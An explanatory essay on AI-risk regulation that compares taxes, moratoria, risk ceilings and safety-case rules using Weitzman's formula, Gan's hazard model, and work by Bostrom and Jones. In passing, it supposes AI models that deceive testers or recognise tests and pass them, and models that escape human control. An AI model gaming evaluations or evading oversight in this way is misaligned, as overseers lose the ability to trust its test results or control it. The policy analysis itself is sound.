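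*Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (Pizer, 1997) applies the contrast between price and quantity controls to climate change. A tax fixes the cost of cutting one more tonne of emissions but leaves the size of the cut uncertain, and permits or quotas do the reverse.

Weitzman's 1974 paper had already worked out when each kind of mistake is worse. His main result is:

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

- **Δ** is how much better society does, on average, under the best fixed price than under the best fixed quantity. If it is negative, the quantity is better.
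- **σ²** is the variance of the marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of cuts. It measures how unsure the regulator is about that cost.
- **C″** is how quickly the marginal cost rises as the cuts get deeper. It is positive.
- **B″** is how quickly the marginal benefit, the benefit of one more unit, changes as the cuts get deeper. It is normally negative, because each further cut does less good than the last.

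The formula for Δ adds two effects. Under a fixed price, firms cut more when cutting is cheap and less when it is expensive, which saves σ²/(2C″) on average. But the total cut also varies, which does damage if the benefits depend heavily on reaching a particular total. This second effect is σ²B″/(2C″²), which is negative.

For the two firms together, C″ is 0.8, because raising the price by 80 cents produces one more tonne of cuts. Suppose the regulator's estimate of the marginal cost is typically off by about $2, so σ² is 4. If the marginal benefit falls by only 20 cents with each extra tonne cut, B″ is −0.2 and Δ is about $1.88, so a price is slightly better. If emissions are close to a level that would poison a river, the marginal benefit might fall by $4 with each extra tonne cut. Then B″ is −4 and Δ is −$10, so the regulator should fix the quantity.

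Regulating by price is better than regulating by quantity when marginal costs change more steeply than marginal benefits, and worse when the reverse is true. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extends this rule to several governments that respond to one another's policies, provided that their uncertainties are independent. That condition would probably not hold for AI, because governments would be unsure about the same models and safety methods.

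The harm from climate change grows steadily with each fraction of a degree, which makes a price on emissions attractive. An AI catastrophe could happen suddenly once a model is capable enough to escape human control. felipecalerof therefore favours hard caps for catastrophic risks, and taxes for harms that grow more gradually, such as unemployment. The proposal would cap the compute that each company may use for research, tax research compute just below the cap, and allow more compute to companies with approved safety cases.

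Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aeroplanes. Offering airlines a price for each flight would be efficient, but a price set too low could bring too few planes, which would be a disaster. Ordering airlines to send the number needed would be wasteful but safer. This supports a firm limit on AI risk. However, a rescue organiser knows roughly how many planes are needed, while nobody knows how capable an AI can be before people lose control of it.

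Uncertainty about benefits does not appear in the formula because it normally hurts both approaches equally. The exception is when costs and benefits tend to be high at the same time. A fixed price then works badly, because firms do less just when society needs them to do more. This may well be true of AI. A model that is good at deceiving its testers would be expensive to make safe, but also among the most important to make safe. If Corvane paid a fixed tax on each unit of risk, it might decide that paying was cheaper than fixing the model.

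*On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes* objects that Weitzman's result holds only if the government has to charge a single fixed rate. A government could instead charge a low rate when the harm is small and a much higher one as it grows. To do this for AI, it would have to know roughly where the danger rises, but it would need the same information to put a cap in the right place.

A limit may still be easier to enforce than a tax when the harm is hard to measure. Weitzman notes that nobody can easily measure how much pollution seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but an inspector can check whether the mine has installed a particular technology. An AI assessor is in a similar position, because deciding whether a safety case meets a standard is difficult but still easier than calculating a risk precisely enough to tax it.

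Moratoria and safety-case requirements both set limits instead of prices, but they differ in what they leave uncertain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes rules that fix the dates of AI development, which leave the risk uncertain, from a risk ceiling, which leaves the length of the delay uncertain.

### Irreversible harm

A government that sets its carbon price too low can raise it the following year, although the extra emissions will have made warming a little worse and some of the damage may last for centuries. If a tax on AI risk were too low, a company might build a model that nobody could control before the government could raise the tax. *To Address AI Risks* similarly argues that humanity could not recover from extinction, which a sudden leap in AI capability might cause before anyone saw the danger, while major changes in the climate happen more slowly.

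The difference also matters for Weitzman's argument. He assumes that people have to live with a regulator's mistake until the regulator revises the rule. If regulators could adjust a rule continually and firms responded at once, it would matter little whether the rule fixed a price or a quantity. After an irreversible catastrophe, by contrast, revising the rule would not help.

This is a good reason not to rely on a tax alone to prevent an AI catastrophe. It does not settle the choice between a moratorium and a safety-case requirement, because either can stop a project before the harm occurs. A moratorium is safer if assessors are likely to approve dangerous models by mistake, but if they are reliable, a safety-case requirement can offer similar protection without stopping safe projects.

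### Whether AI has a clean substitute

By the time *To Address AI Risks* appeared, solar panels cost about 1/400 of what they had in 1975, and solar power was cheaper than coal. Governments could then ask power companies to change their equipment without asking the public to give up electricity. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, also benefited from substitutes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the treaty's success to clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternative technologies, and financial arrangements that made it attractive to developing countries.

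*To Address AI Risks* doubts that safe AI will ever have the kind of commercial advantage over unsafe AI that solar power has over coal. A company that spends less time on safety can sell a more capable model sooner. Clean and dirty power stations produce the same electricity, but a safe AI may have to be less capable than an unsafe one.

O'Neill and colleagues suggest specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as a possible substitute for advanced AI. They also cite a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "scientist AI", which would explain the world without acting in it. These systems might provide many of the same scientific benefits at much lower risk. They would be less useful to customers who want an agent to do a whole job, so companies would still have a reason to build agents.

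Better safeguards could also make the same kind of model less dangerous, much as a filter cleans the exhaust from a factory. *To Address AI Risks* expects such measures to cost very little compared with the trillions of dollars needed to rebuild the world's energy systems. If so, a small subsidy might achieve a lot. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes research in which taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development could each reduce risk, but only the taxes could lead to overregulation and too little innovation. However, nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model reliably safe at any price, so a subsidy can only speed up the search for a safeguard.

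If the firms in the two-firm example had no cleaner equipment to install, they could reduce emissions only by producing less, and any rule that achieved a 10-tonne cut would cost $200. A carbon price of $8 per tonne would not reduce emissions, because the firms would rather pay $8 than lose $20 of output. Similarly, a strict safety-case requirement costs less than a moratorium only if developers have some way to make their models safe enough to pass.

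## Risk and delay under each policy in an economic model

If a developer must make its models safer before it may continue, the length of the delay depends on how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody has measured. The economist Li Gan built a model in which a regulator must choose a rule before learning how productive safety research is. Gan used it to compare several kinds of pause with a risk ceiling, a legal maximum on developers' estimated risk.

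### How the model works

Gan models a single lab as it progresses from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts, a period taken from the AI Futures Project's example. Capability, F, rises from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second. At full speed, with no regulation, the lab takes 18 months to get from one to the other.

At full speed, the lab uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Its total compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling the compute for capability research doubles the speed of that research. Better models also speed it up, by a factor of ten by the end. As a result, the lab needs about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability range and only three to cover the second.

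The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan measures the danger as a hazard rate, the monthly rate at which the catastrophe would strike a world that had so far escaped it. State hazard comes from operating a model of a given capability, so it adds up with every month the model is in use. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how much capability the lab gains, however long that takes. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge that lowers both:

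λ = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S)

- **λ** is the hazard rate.
- **h(F)** is the state hazard per month, before any safety knowledge.
- **k(F)** is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and **v** is the capability gained per month.
- **S** is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

Adding up the hazard rate over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is then:

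P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

If the lab slows down without learning anything, it faces the same step hazard and more months of state hazard, so the total risk goes up. Gan takes this accounting from *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026), by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner. In a 2020 paper, Aschenbrenner had argued that faster economic growth could be safer overall. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), larger economies in that model run a greater risk each year but may spend fewer years at risk, because they sooner become rich enough to invest heavily in safety. The lab in Gan's model can move compute into safety research at any time, without getting richer first, so whether a delay helps depends on how much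 the lab learns from it.

### Where the numbers come from

The model's most important inputs are guesses. Gan takes them from the AI Futures Project, which offered a 75% risk at full speed and a 40% risk under a safety-case regime only "for the sake of example". Gan then uses these figures to calculate how productive safety research would have to be.

Gan represents the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the start. During the pause, the lab's compute stays constant and safety research keeps its usual 5% share. Afterwards, the lab follows the full-speed path. The risk comes out at 40% only if each month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Twelve months of research then reduce the later cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, about 36% of its original level. Operating the first model during the pause adds 0.018, bringing the total to 0.511, which corresponds to a 40%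 probability.

Representing safety cases as a year's pause at the start is odd, because the AI Futures Project proposed them as something better than a pause. Gan also assumed that this pause would bring the risk down to 40%, so the model cannot test whether a safety-case regime would have that effect. It can only show what else follows from that assumption.

Estimates of this risk vary. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, reports that the researcher Greenblatt also puts it at 75% if developers make almost no safety effort. But the forecasting group Samotsvety put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and the median answers in surveys of AI researchers are between 5% and 10%. A lower starting risk would lower every risk figure in the model, but it would not change how productive safety research has to be for a ceiling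 to work, as long as the regulator tightened the ceiling in proportion. The assumed effect of the pause matters more for that question. Under the companion paper's alternative assumptions about this effect, the monthly gain in safety knowledge ranged from 0.060 to 0.117, compared with 0.086 in the main scenario.

### Fixed dates or fixed hazard

A fixed-length pause ends on schedule regardless of what the lab has learned about safety, whereas a risk ceiling lets the lab advance only as fast as its safety knowledge allows. If safety research progresses more slowly than the regulator hoped, the result is more remaining risk under a pause and a longer delay under a ceiling.

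Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. At the safety-research productivity that Gan derived from the 40% figure, this ceiling delays development by exactly 12 months. The table shows how the ceiling compares, if safety research is less productive, with a 12-month pause in which the lab moves its capability-research compute into safety research. The pause starts at the best date in each case. The risk at full speed is 75% in every row.

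| Productivity of safety research | Delay under the ceiling | Risk under the ceiling | Delay under the pause | Risk under the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the main scenario | 12 months | 65% | 12 months | 20% |
| Half of that | 25 months | 82% | 12 months | 40% |
| A quarter of that | 52 months | 95% | 12 months | 54% |

A ceiling on risk can raise the total risk from 75% to 95% because it applies to each month separately. In the main scenario, the lab develops at full speed until month 13, when its hazard reaches the ceiling. By then, its cumulative hazard is about 0.20. It then spends nearly 17 months at the ceiling, which adds 0.83. When safety research is weaker, the lab has to stay at the ceiling for longer, and the monthly risks keep adding up.

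The size of this effect depends on an assumption about how dangerous the models are. To keep the full-speed risk at 75% in every row, Gan assumes that the models are less dangerous to begin with when safety research is weaker. If the models stay equally dangerous and only the research changes, halving its productivity raises the full-speed risk to 94%. The ceiling then reduces the risk only to 88%, and the delay grows to almost 33 months. Under either assumption, a regulator that had promised a delay of about a year could not keep that promise.

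The lab in this comparison also does nothing about the ceiling until it reaches it, although it could have foreseen the problem and done more safety research earlier. Gan describes this behaviour as a simple rule for the simulation, not the best way to comply. A competent assessor might reject it.

### Whether a ceiling and a deadline can both hold

A government might want to promise both a maximum hazard and a maximum delay. Gan sets the maximum delay at 12 months, the AI Futures Project's rough estimate of how long China would need to catch up if American development halted. The lab then has 30 months, the 18 it would have taken at full speed plus the 12 months of delay.

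The time it needs depends on the last and most capable model. Without any safety knowledge, that model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times to reach the ceiling.

The lab can speed this up by moving compute into safety research, but with sharply diminishing returns. Going from 5% of its compute to 100% multiplies the safety share by 20 and the rate of learning by only 2.74. At that maximum rate, each halving takes 2.9 months. The lab therefore needs at least 17.2 months:

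minimum time = ln(57) / 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months

Here 0.236 is the most safety knowledge the lab can gain in a month. The resulting minimum of 17.2 months fits within 30 months. If safety research were half as productive, the minimum would be 34.4 months, and no rule could satisfy both promises. To fit within 30 months, safety research must be at least 17.2/30, or about 57%, as productive as in the main scenario. The true threshold is higher, because this calculation assumes the lab puts all its compute into safety research, which leaves none to build the model.

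If safety research progressed too slowly, a strict ceiling would become in effect a moratorium, even for a developer that did everything its assessor asked.

### Learning before building

Gan describes one policy, learn-then-replay, that can keep both promises. The lab puts all its compute into safety research for a year and doesn't build more capable systems during that time. It then follows its original development path with a one-year delay.

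The second phase takes a small share of a company's compute because compute keeps growing. Suppose a company has 200,000 chips and would have used 100,000 of them for capability research at the start. A year later it has the equivalent of 800,000. It needs 100,000 of these, or an eighth, to match the first month of its original plan, and the same fraction is enough in every later month. The other seven-eighths can go to safety research.

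This policy meets the ceiling and the deadline if safety research is at least 69% as productive as in the main scenario. At 69%, it leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% for full speed in the main scenario. If safety research is as productive as in the main scenario, the policy's risk is 2%. If it is between 57% and 69% as productive, Gan cannot say whether any policy would work.

In exchange for this safety, customers go without the lab's services until month 30. Gan puts their loss at 13% of the services' value over five years and 100% over the first two. The five-year percentage is smaller because services become much more valuable as AI improves. At full speed, five years of services are worth almost 14 times as much as the first two years of services. If development at full speed took 36 months instead of 18, customers would wait until month 48 and lose 43% of the value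 over five years. These figures don't account for the possibility that a catastrophe ends the services altogether.

Better evidence about safety research would reduce the services customers lose under the policy. If a regulator could rule out safety research being less productive than in the main scenario, it could choose a version with seven and a half months of learning. The lab would then use 21% of its compute for capability research, 40% for safety research and 39% for customers until it reached the final milestone. Customers would lose 4.1% of services over five years and about half over two years, and the remaining risk would be 8%.

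Under learn-then-replay, the lab may not build a more capable model for the first year, whatever evidence of safety it has. In this economic model, then, the known way to keep a strict risk ceiling without an open-ended delay begins with something close to a moratorium, but it requires safety research, which a simpler ban might stop.

The result also shows that labs can comply with the same monthly ceiling and run very different risks. In the main scenario, a lab that learns first runs a 2% risk, while one that races to the ceiling and then slows down runs a 65% risk. Over 30 months, the ceiling guarantees only that the total risk will not exceed 77%, which is higher than the risk at full speed. A limit on the cumulative hazard over the whole period would cap the total risk directly, though the lab would face the same shortage of time.

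All of this assumes that what researchers learn from today's models will still protect people from much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge lost its value as models became stronger, learn-then-replay would need safety research to be slightly more productive than in the main scenario.

### Pauses that teach nothing

If safety research is useless, the lab learns nothing during a pause. If its compute also stayed fixed, the pause would only add months of exposure to the current model. In practice, chips would keep accumulating, and this compute overhang could make progress unusually fast when the pause ends.

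People usually cite the overhang as a reason not to pause. The AI Futures Project warns that compute left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement collapsed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists an overhang of compute and algorithms among many ways a pause could do more harm than good.

In Gan's model the overhang can reduce risk. After a 12-month pause the lab has four times as much compute, so it passes through the later and more dangerous levels of capability faster and spends less time operating each model. If the pause comes at the start, waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard and the faster finish subtracts 0.201. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%, even if nobody learns anything during the pause. A later pause is less favourable because the lab waits with a more dangerous model in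 operation. Pauses that begin after month 12.8 raise the risk, and one that begins in month 15 raises it by almost eight percentage points.

This is weak evidence that an overhang is harmless. Gan assumes that step hazard depends only on how much capability the lab gains, so making three months' worth of progress in one month adds no danger. People who worry about the overhang believe the faster pace would add danger, because researchers would have less time to notice problems with one model before the next arrived. Gan acknowledges that catching up after a pause could add risk if the hazard rose more than proportionally with speed.

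The overhang also shortens the delay from a pause. In the model, a 12-month pause at the start postpones the final milestone by only 5.2 months, because the lab makes up most of the lost time. felipecalerof similarly objects that progress would "snap back" after the six-month pause proposed in 2023, and that if this happened just as AI was becoming dangerous, people would have less time to prepare than without a pause.

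Regulators could prevent much of this by limiting how fast developers restart, as the learn-then-replay policy does. After a 12-month pause spent partly on safety research, the risk in the main scenario is about 20% if the lab resumes with its usual share of a much larger stock of compute. It is about 15% if the lab has to follow its original path a year late.

### How the ranking changes with the technology

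Gan repeated the comparison for ten versions of safety technology, adjusting each rule so that no milestone arrived more than 12 months late. Meeting this limit means loosening the ceiling where safety research is weak. The table gives the percentage-point change in the risk of catastrophe, starting from 75%.

| Version | Pause with safety research | Pause with all compute serving customers | Risk ceiling |
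|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | −54.8 | −12.3 | −10.5 |
| Safety research a quarter as productive | −20.8 | −6.4 | +24.5 |
| Safety research half as productive | −35.0 | −8.2 | +20.8 |
| Safety research 1.5 times as productive | −65.5 | −16.7 | −60.1 |
| Productivity triples as capability rises | −55.3 | −13.4 | −65.0 |
| Half of safety knowledge fades as capability rises | −41.9 | −9.5 | +1.9 |
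| Safety research speeds up as compute grows | −67.8 | −16.6 | −73.7 |
| A fifth of safety compute also advances capability | −48.7 | −12.3 | +23.9 |
| A quarter of the danger comes after the final milestone | −54.3 | −11.2 | −19.8 |
| State hazard continues after the final milestone | −55.5 | −11.8 | −52.3 |

The pause with safety research reduces the risk in every version, by 21 to 68 points. The ceiling's effect ranges from a 24-point increase to a 74-point reduction. It reduces risk more than that pause in only two versions, both of which make late safety research more productive. A lab under the ceiling waits mostly near the end, when it is already operating a dangerous model. New knowledge then has less time to be useful, unless research has become much faster or the danger continues afterwards.

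The effect of a pause depends heavily on what the lab may do during it. A pause in which all compute goes to serving customers, like the AI Futures Project's stopgap, reduces the risk by only 6 to 17 points. Gan assumes the lab still learns at half its usual rate during such a pause, for example by studying the models its customers use.

Requiring minimum shares of compute for safety research and customers also reduces the risk, by 15 to 71 points. In the main scenario, the minimums cut capability research to 7.7% of compute and raise safety research to 25%, which lowers the risk by 58.6 points, slightly more than the pause does. The AI Futures Project had considered such minimums worse than a well-run safety-case regime.

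The ceiling does poorly because the lab is short-sighted. If assessors looked a year ahead and made the lab prepare, a ceiling could do far better, as learn-then-replay shows. Gan also assumes that the regulator always knows the hazard exactly, which no real assessor does. The results therefore support doing safety research early more strongly than they support choosing a moratorium over a safety-case requirement.

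### When slowing down is worth most

The AI Futures Project thinks it is better to slow down late in AI development, when going too fast is more dangerous and AI systems are capable enough to help with alignment and governance. A fixed limit on research compute adds most of its delay earlier, while models are still fairly weak. Under a good safety-case regime, developers could move quickly while the evidence of safety was strong and slow down when it weakened.

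felipecalerof reaches a similar conclusion by way of "critical windows", the ranges of capability in which preparation is most effective but the worst dangers have not yet arrived. Safety researchers could test the kinds of system that worry them, and governments could prepare for unemployment as it began to appear. Nobody will know exactly where such a window starts, so a single pause could easily miss it. Researchers might also run out of useful things to learn at one level of capability and need to move up a little. felipecalerof therefore prefers limits that rise gradually and that officials can tighten or loosen.

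Gan's main scenario gives the opposite answer. If the lab resumes the same path after a short pause, the value of each month is:

value of a month = mA − w

- **m** is the safety knowledge the lab gains in that month.
- **A** is the cumulative hazard still ahead, which the new knowledge will reduce.
- **w** is the hazard of operating the current model while waiting.

At the start, a month of pause is worth about 0.117 of cumulative hazard (0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002). The value then declines because less danger lies ahead and the current model becomes riskier to keep running. After month 15.9 it is negative, so a pause with the usual amount of safety research does more harm than good.

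Delaying a 12-month pause helped appreciably only when Gan changed two assumptions about safety research together. When safety research became three times as productive by the end, the best time to pause was still the start. When half of all safety knowledge lost its value along the way, the best date moved only to month 2.1, with almost no benefit from waiting. With both changes, the best date was month 9.2, and pausing then reduced the risk by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 for pausing immediately.

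Both conditions are plausible. Amodei's argument that researchers could have learned little from the models of 2023 implies that safety research improves with capability, and methods developed on weak models may well fail on strong ones. But the benefit of waiting in this example is only three points, and a regulator that waited too long could lose far more. A ceiling further limits when a pause can begin. With a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, a 12-month pause in this version must begin between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it begins earlier, the lab learns too little to protect the final models, and if it begins later, the lab has already exceeded the ceiling.

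Gan's model probably understates how much safety cases could help late in development, because the lab in the model can respond to danger only by slowing down and learning more. A real developer could also withdraw a misaligned model or switch to a safer design.

Bostrom argues for an even later pause, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly until they had artificial general intelligence (AGI), then wait briefly before deploying it fully. Bostrom expects safety research to advance very rapidly for the first weeks or months after researchers have the real system to study, fairly rapidly for about another year, and more slowly after that. For many of the starting risks he considers, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years, and it is sometimes worth speeding up earlier development to reach this period of rapid safety research sooner.

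The two models differ most on how dangerous it is to wait after building a powerful system. In Bostrom's main version, the harm of waiting is that people continue to die from ordinary causes and benefits arrive later. In Gan's main scenario, a lab that reached the final milestone at full speed would face a state hazard of about 0.6 a month, so just operating the model for another month would carry up to a 45% chance of catastrophe. A late pause makes sense only if developers can contain the system while they study it, and the Hugging Face break-in is a reason to doubt that they reliably can.

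Bostrom also judges outcomes differently. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people alive now, most of whom will die within decades unless medicine improves dramatically. In its simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so launching immediately increases life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below about 97%. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept far less risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. In a note on the online version, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says the paper does not cover timing to minimise existential risk. The blogger haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as a case for acceleration, and calls that position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

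### Rules that respond to evidence

Part of Bostrom's analysis supports safety cases more directly. In one version, decision-makers do not know how dangerous a new system is. They start by treating seven possible risk levels, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, so their initial estimate is 50%. From time to time they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk.

Leaving aside any safety improvements, passing even one such test would lower the average estimate from 50% to about 20%, and failing it would raise the estimate to about 80%. Decision-makers who respond to the results can launch a safe system early and hold back a dangerous one, which a fixed-length pause does not allow.

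The benefit depends on tests that show how a model would behave after launch. If a dangerous model recognised every test and always passed, a pass would provide no information and the decision-makers' estimate would stay at 50%. If they trusted the result anyway, they would launch some of the most dangerous systems early. A fixed pause would be safer in that case, since a model cannot shorten it by behaving well during tests.

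In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) also favour a rule that changes with the evidence. In their model, a technology is either good or harmful, and nobody knows which. People can learn by expanding it, which is risky because they cannot undo the expansion, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. The firm that decides how fast to expand may know more than the regulator, but it may also ignore some of the harm to others or stand to gain more than its share from success.

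Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best protection against the worst case. The limit caps how far the firm may expand the technology in each period, and the regulator raises the cap as it learns. The firm can always go more slowly if it has private evidence of danger. Under some technical conditions, no other rule offers the same guarantee without giving the regulator a reason to replace it later. The result still holds if waiting gives people time to make a harmful technology safe.

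Like a moratorium, an adaptive speed limit is a hard cap that a firm cannot pay to exceed. Like a safety-case requirement, it lets development continue as evidence of safety accumulates, but the regulator sets the limit using its own knowledge, so a firm does not have to prove its case before each step. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 call for a pause premature in hindsight, because stronger models had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They do not say how strict the limit should be now, or who should set it.

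## What each policy costs in innovation

Any rule that holds back a dangerous model also holds back the model's benefits. A moratorium affects every developer above its threshold, while a safety-case requirement holds back only developers that fail or are still waiting for a decision. However, a safety-case requirement also makes companies pay for evidence without knowing whether an assessor will accept it.

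| Cost | Under a moratorium | Under a safety-case requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed capabilities | Certain, for every developer above the line | Only for developers that cannot pass, unless nobody can |
| Compliance work | Small: records of chips and training runs | Large: tests, red teams, monitoring and documents |
| Waiting for approval | None, because there is no application to make | Weeks or months at each gate |
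| Uncertainty that deters investment | High if the ban has no end date | High if the standard is vague or keeps changing |
| Barriers to small firms | Low, since the ban stops the leaders too | High if the rule covers them, because a safety case has large fixed costs |

A ban with a fixed end date holds back a lot of innovation but is easy to plan around. In the earlier example, Corvane knew it could start training in month nineteen, so it could hire staff and order chips for that date. Under the safety-case requirement it started in month six, but its investors could not have known that the assessor would accept its second application. If they had expected one application in three to fail, they would have wanted each successful run to earn 50% more to make up for the failures.

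### How much a halt would forgo

Matthew Barnett, who warned in 2023 that a pause might never end, has since compared pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. Progress in most other technologies came to depend on electricity. Simple growth models predict that AI able to substitute for human labour would raise economic growth tenfold or more. If they are right, a pause would cost far more than the AI industry's present share of the economy suggests.

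A commenter replied that growth would still accelerate to well above 5% a year even if AI systems never became more intelligent than those of 2027, because companies would keep adapting them to uses such as robotics. The commenter expected robots to replace at least 10% of manual labour by 2030, even with a pause. Barnett was confident that they would not, with or without a pause. He added that limiting the supply of chips, as many supporters of a pause want, would also slow robotics, since developers generate much of the training data for robots in computer simulations.

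Both forecasts are guesses, but a simple calculation shows how much they matter. Suppose advanced AI would raise growth from 2% a year to 10%, and a pause delays this by one year. If growth stays at 2% during the pause, people will be about 7% poorer at every later date than they would have been without it. If existing models raise growth to 5% during the pause, they will be about 4.5% poorer. After a ten-year pause, the figures are 53% and 37%. A long pause is very expensive even if the commenter is right about existing models. A short one costs much less, although the loss from a one-year pause with 2% growth would rise from 7% to 15% if advanced AI raised growth to 20%.

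The comparison with electricity also depends on what the ban covers. A ban on all AI would be like switching off the generators. A frontier-only pause is closer to a ban on bigger power stations, which would still let people wire houses and invent appliances. Even this narrower ban would have been disastrous in 1880, before the first public power stations opened, but it would have mattered much less in 1980. Nobody knows whether AI today is closer to electricity in 1880 or in 1980.

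In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI policy, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) expect most of the economic gains from AI to come from applying it rather than developing it, and they expect competition to pass much of the value to users. This supports the view that a short frontier pause would sacrifice little of the gain, since hospitals and offices have barely begun to use existing models. It gives less support to a long pause, because new applications would be limited to the models already developed.

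*Stop the AI Pause*, the R Street Institute's criticism of the 2023 open letter, warned that a halt might delay or prevent advances in the early detection of strokes, heart attacks and cancers, and in treatments for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. Researchers at the Cleveland Clinic had described this work to its writers. But the paper also said that many such breakthroughs would already take years to develop and adopt. If so, six months without larger training runs would probably have delayed few treatments by the full six months, since trials and other slow steps could have continued.

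### What existing models could still deliver

During a frontier-only pause, existing capabilities would keep getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Their study for the research group Epoch AI, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that this cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

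A pause would interrupt part of this trend. OpenAI had to train GPT-5.6 Luna, and the AI Futures Project's stopgap would bar frontier companies from training models of any size. Costs could then fall only through cheaper chips, better software for running existing models, and competition on price. A ban on only the largest training runs would still allow small, efficient models. But companies often improve small models by training them on the outputs of larger ones, and they could no longer train new models at the largest scale.

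Prices also fall fastest for new capabilities. Roodman and Bye found a 75-fold annual decline at first and a 4.7-fold decline two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competition drives the price down. Nobody would reach new levels during a pause, so the slower rate is probably the better guide. A job that cost $100 at the start of an eighteen-month pause would cost about $2 at the end if prices fell 13-fold a year, and about $10 if they fell 4.7-fold. Even at $10, many more people could afford the job.

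These rates are uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates ranging from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold a year at some levels of performance. Scoring well on a benchmark also differs from finishing a piece of work. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that real jobs involve retries, checks and a person who approves the result, and expected their total cost to fall much more slowly. Another reader asked how much of the decline came from investors covering AI companies' losses.

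Lower prices do not help with a task that no existing model can do. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the standard it expects of an employee. If a pause had begun that month, companies could have narrowed the gap with better tools and instructions, but they would have had to wait for a more capable model.

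Existing capabilities would also spread. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. In a pause with a high compute threshold, these models might catch up. Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, partly because there were more chips and partly because newer chips suit the work better.

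A moratorium on data centres, such as the Sanders bill, would restrict the supply of chips while leaving frontier training legal in existing buildings. Customers would pay more to use today's models, and companies could still train more dangerous ones. A data-centre moratorium may therefore prevent more useful AI per month of frontier delay than a ban on large training runs would.

### Weighing growth against extinction

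Whether such losses are worth accepting depends on how much danger they avert. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, built a simple model in which advanced AI makes people richer but might kill everyone. Society should run the AI for another year as long as:

δ × v ≤ g

- **δ** is the chance of extinction from running the AI for a year.
- **g** is the growth in consumption that the year brings.
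- **v** is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and an average person consumes about $40,000, so Jones sets v at 6.

As people get richer, the value of life relative to consumption (v) rises, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. At some point further growth is no longer worth the risk. If the growth rate (g) is 10% and the risk (δ) is 1%, society should stop when v reaches 10.

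How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing approaches a ceiling, however wealthy people become.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
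| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

In the middle row, v equals 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when *c* is about 1.57, after four and a half years of 10% growth. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not run the AI at all, whichever γ is right, because 2% × 6 is 12%, already more than the 10% growth. Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up", but the example is useful because it shows that a small change in the estimated risk can change the result from decades of growth to an immediate stop.

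In a second version of the model, society takes the whole risk at once. With γ at 2, it should accept at most a 4.9% chance of extinction for 10% growth, and only 7.1% for infinite consumption. But if AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, the acceptable risk for 10% growth rises to 29%. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. On this reasoning, medical progress is a much better argument against a pause than economic growth.

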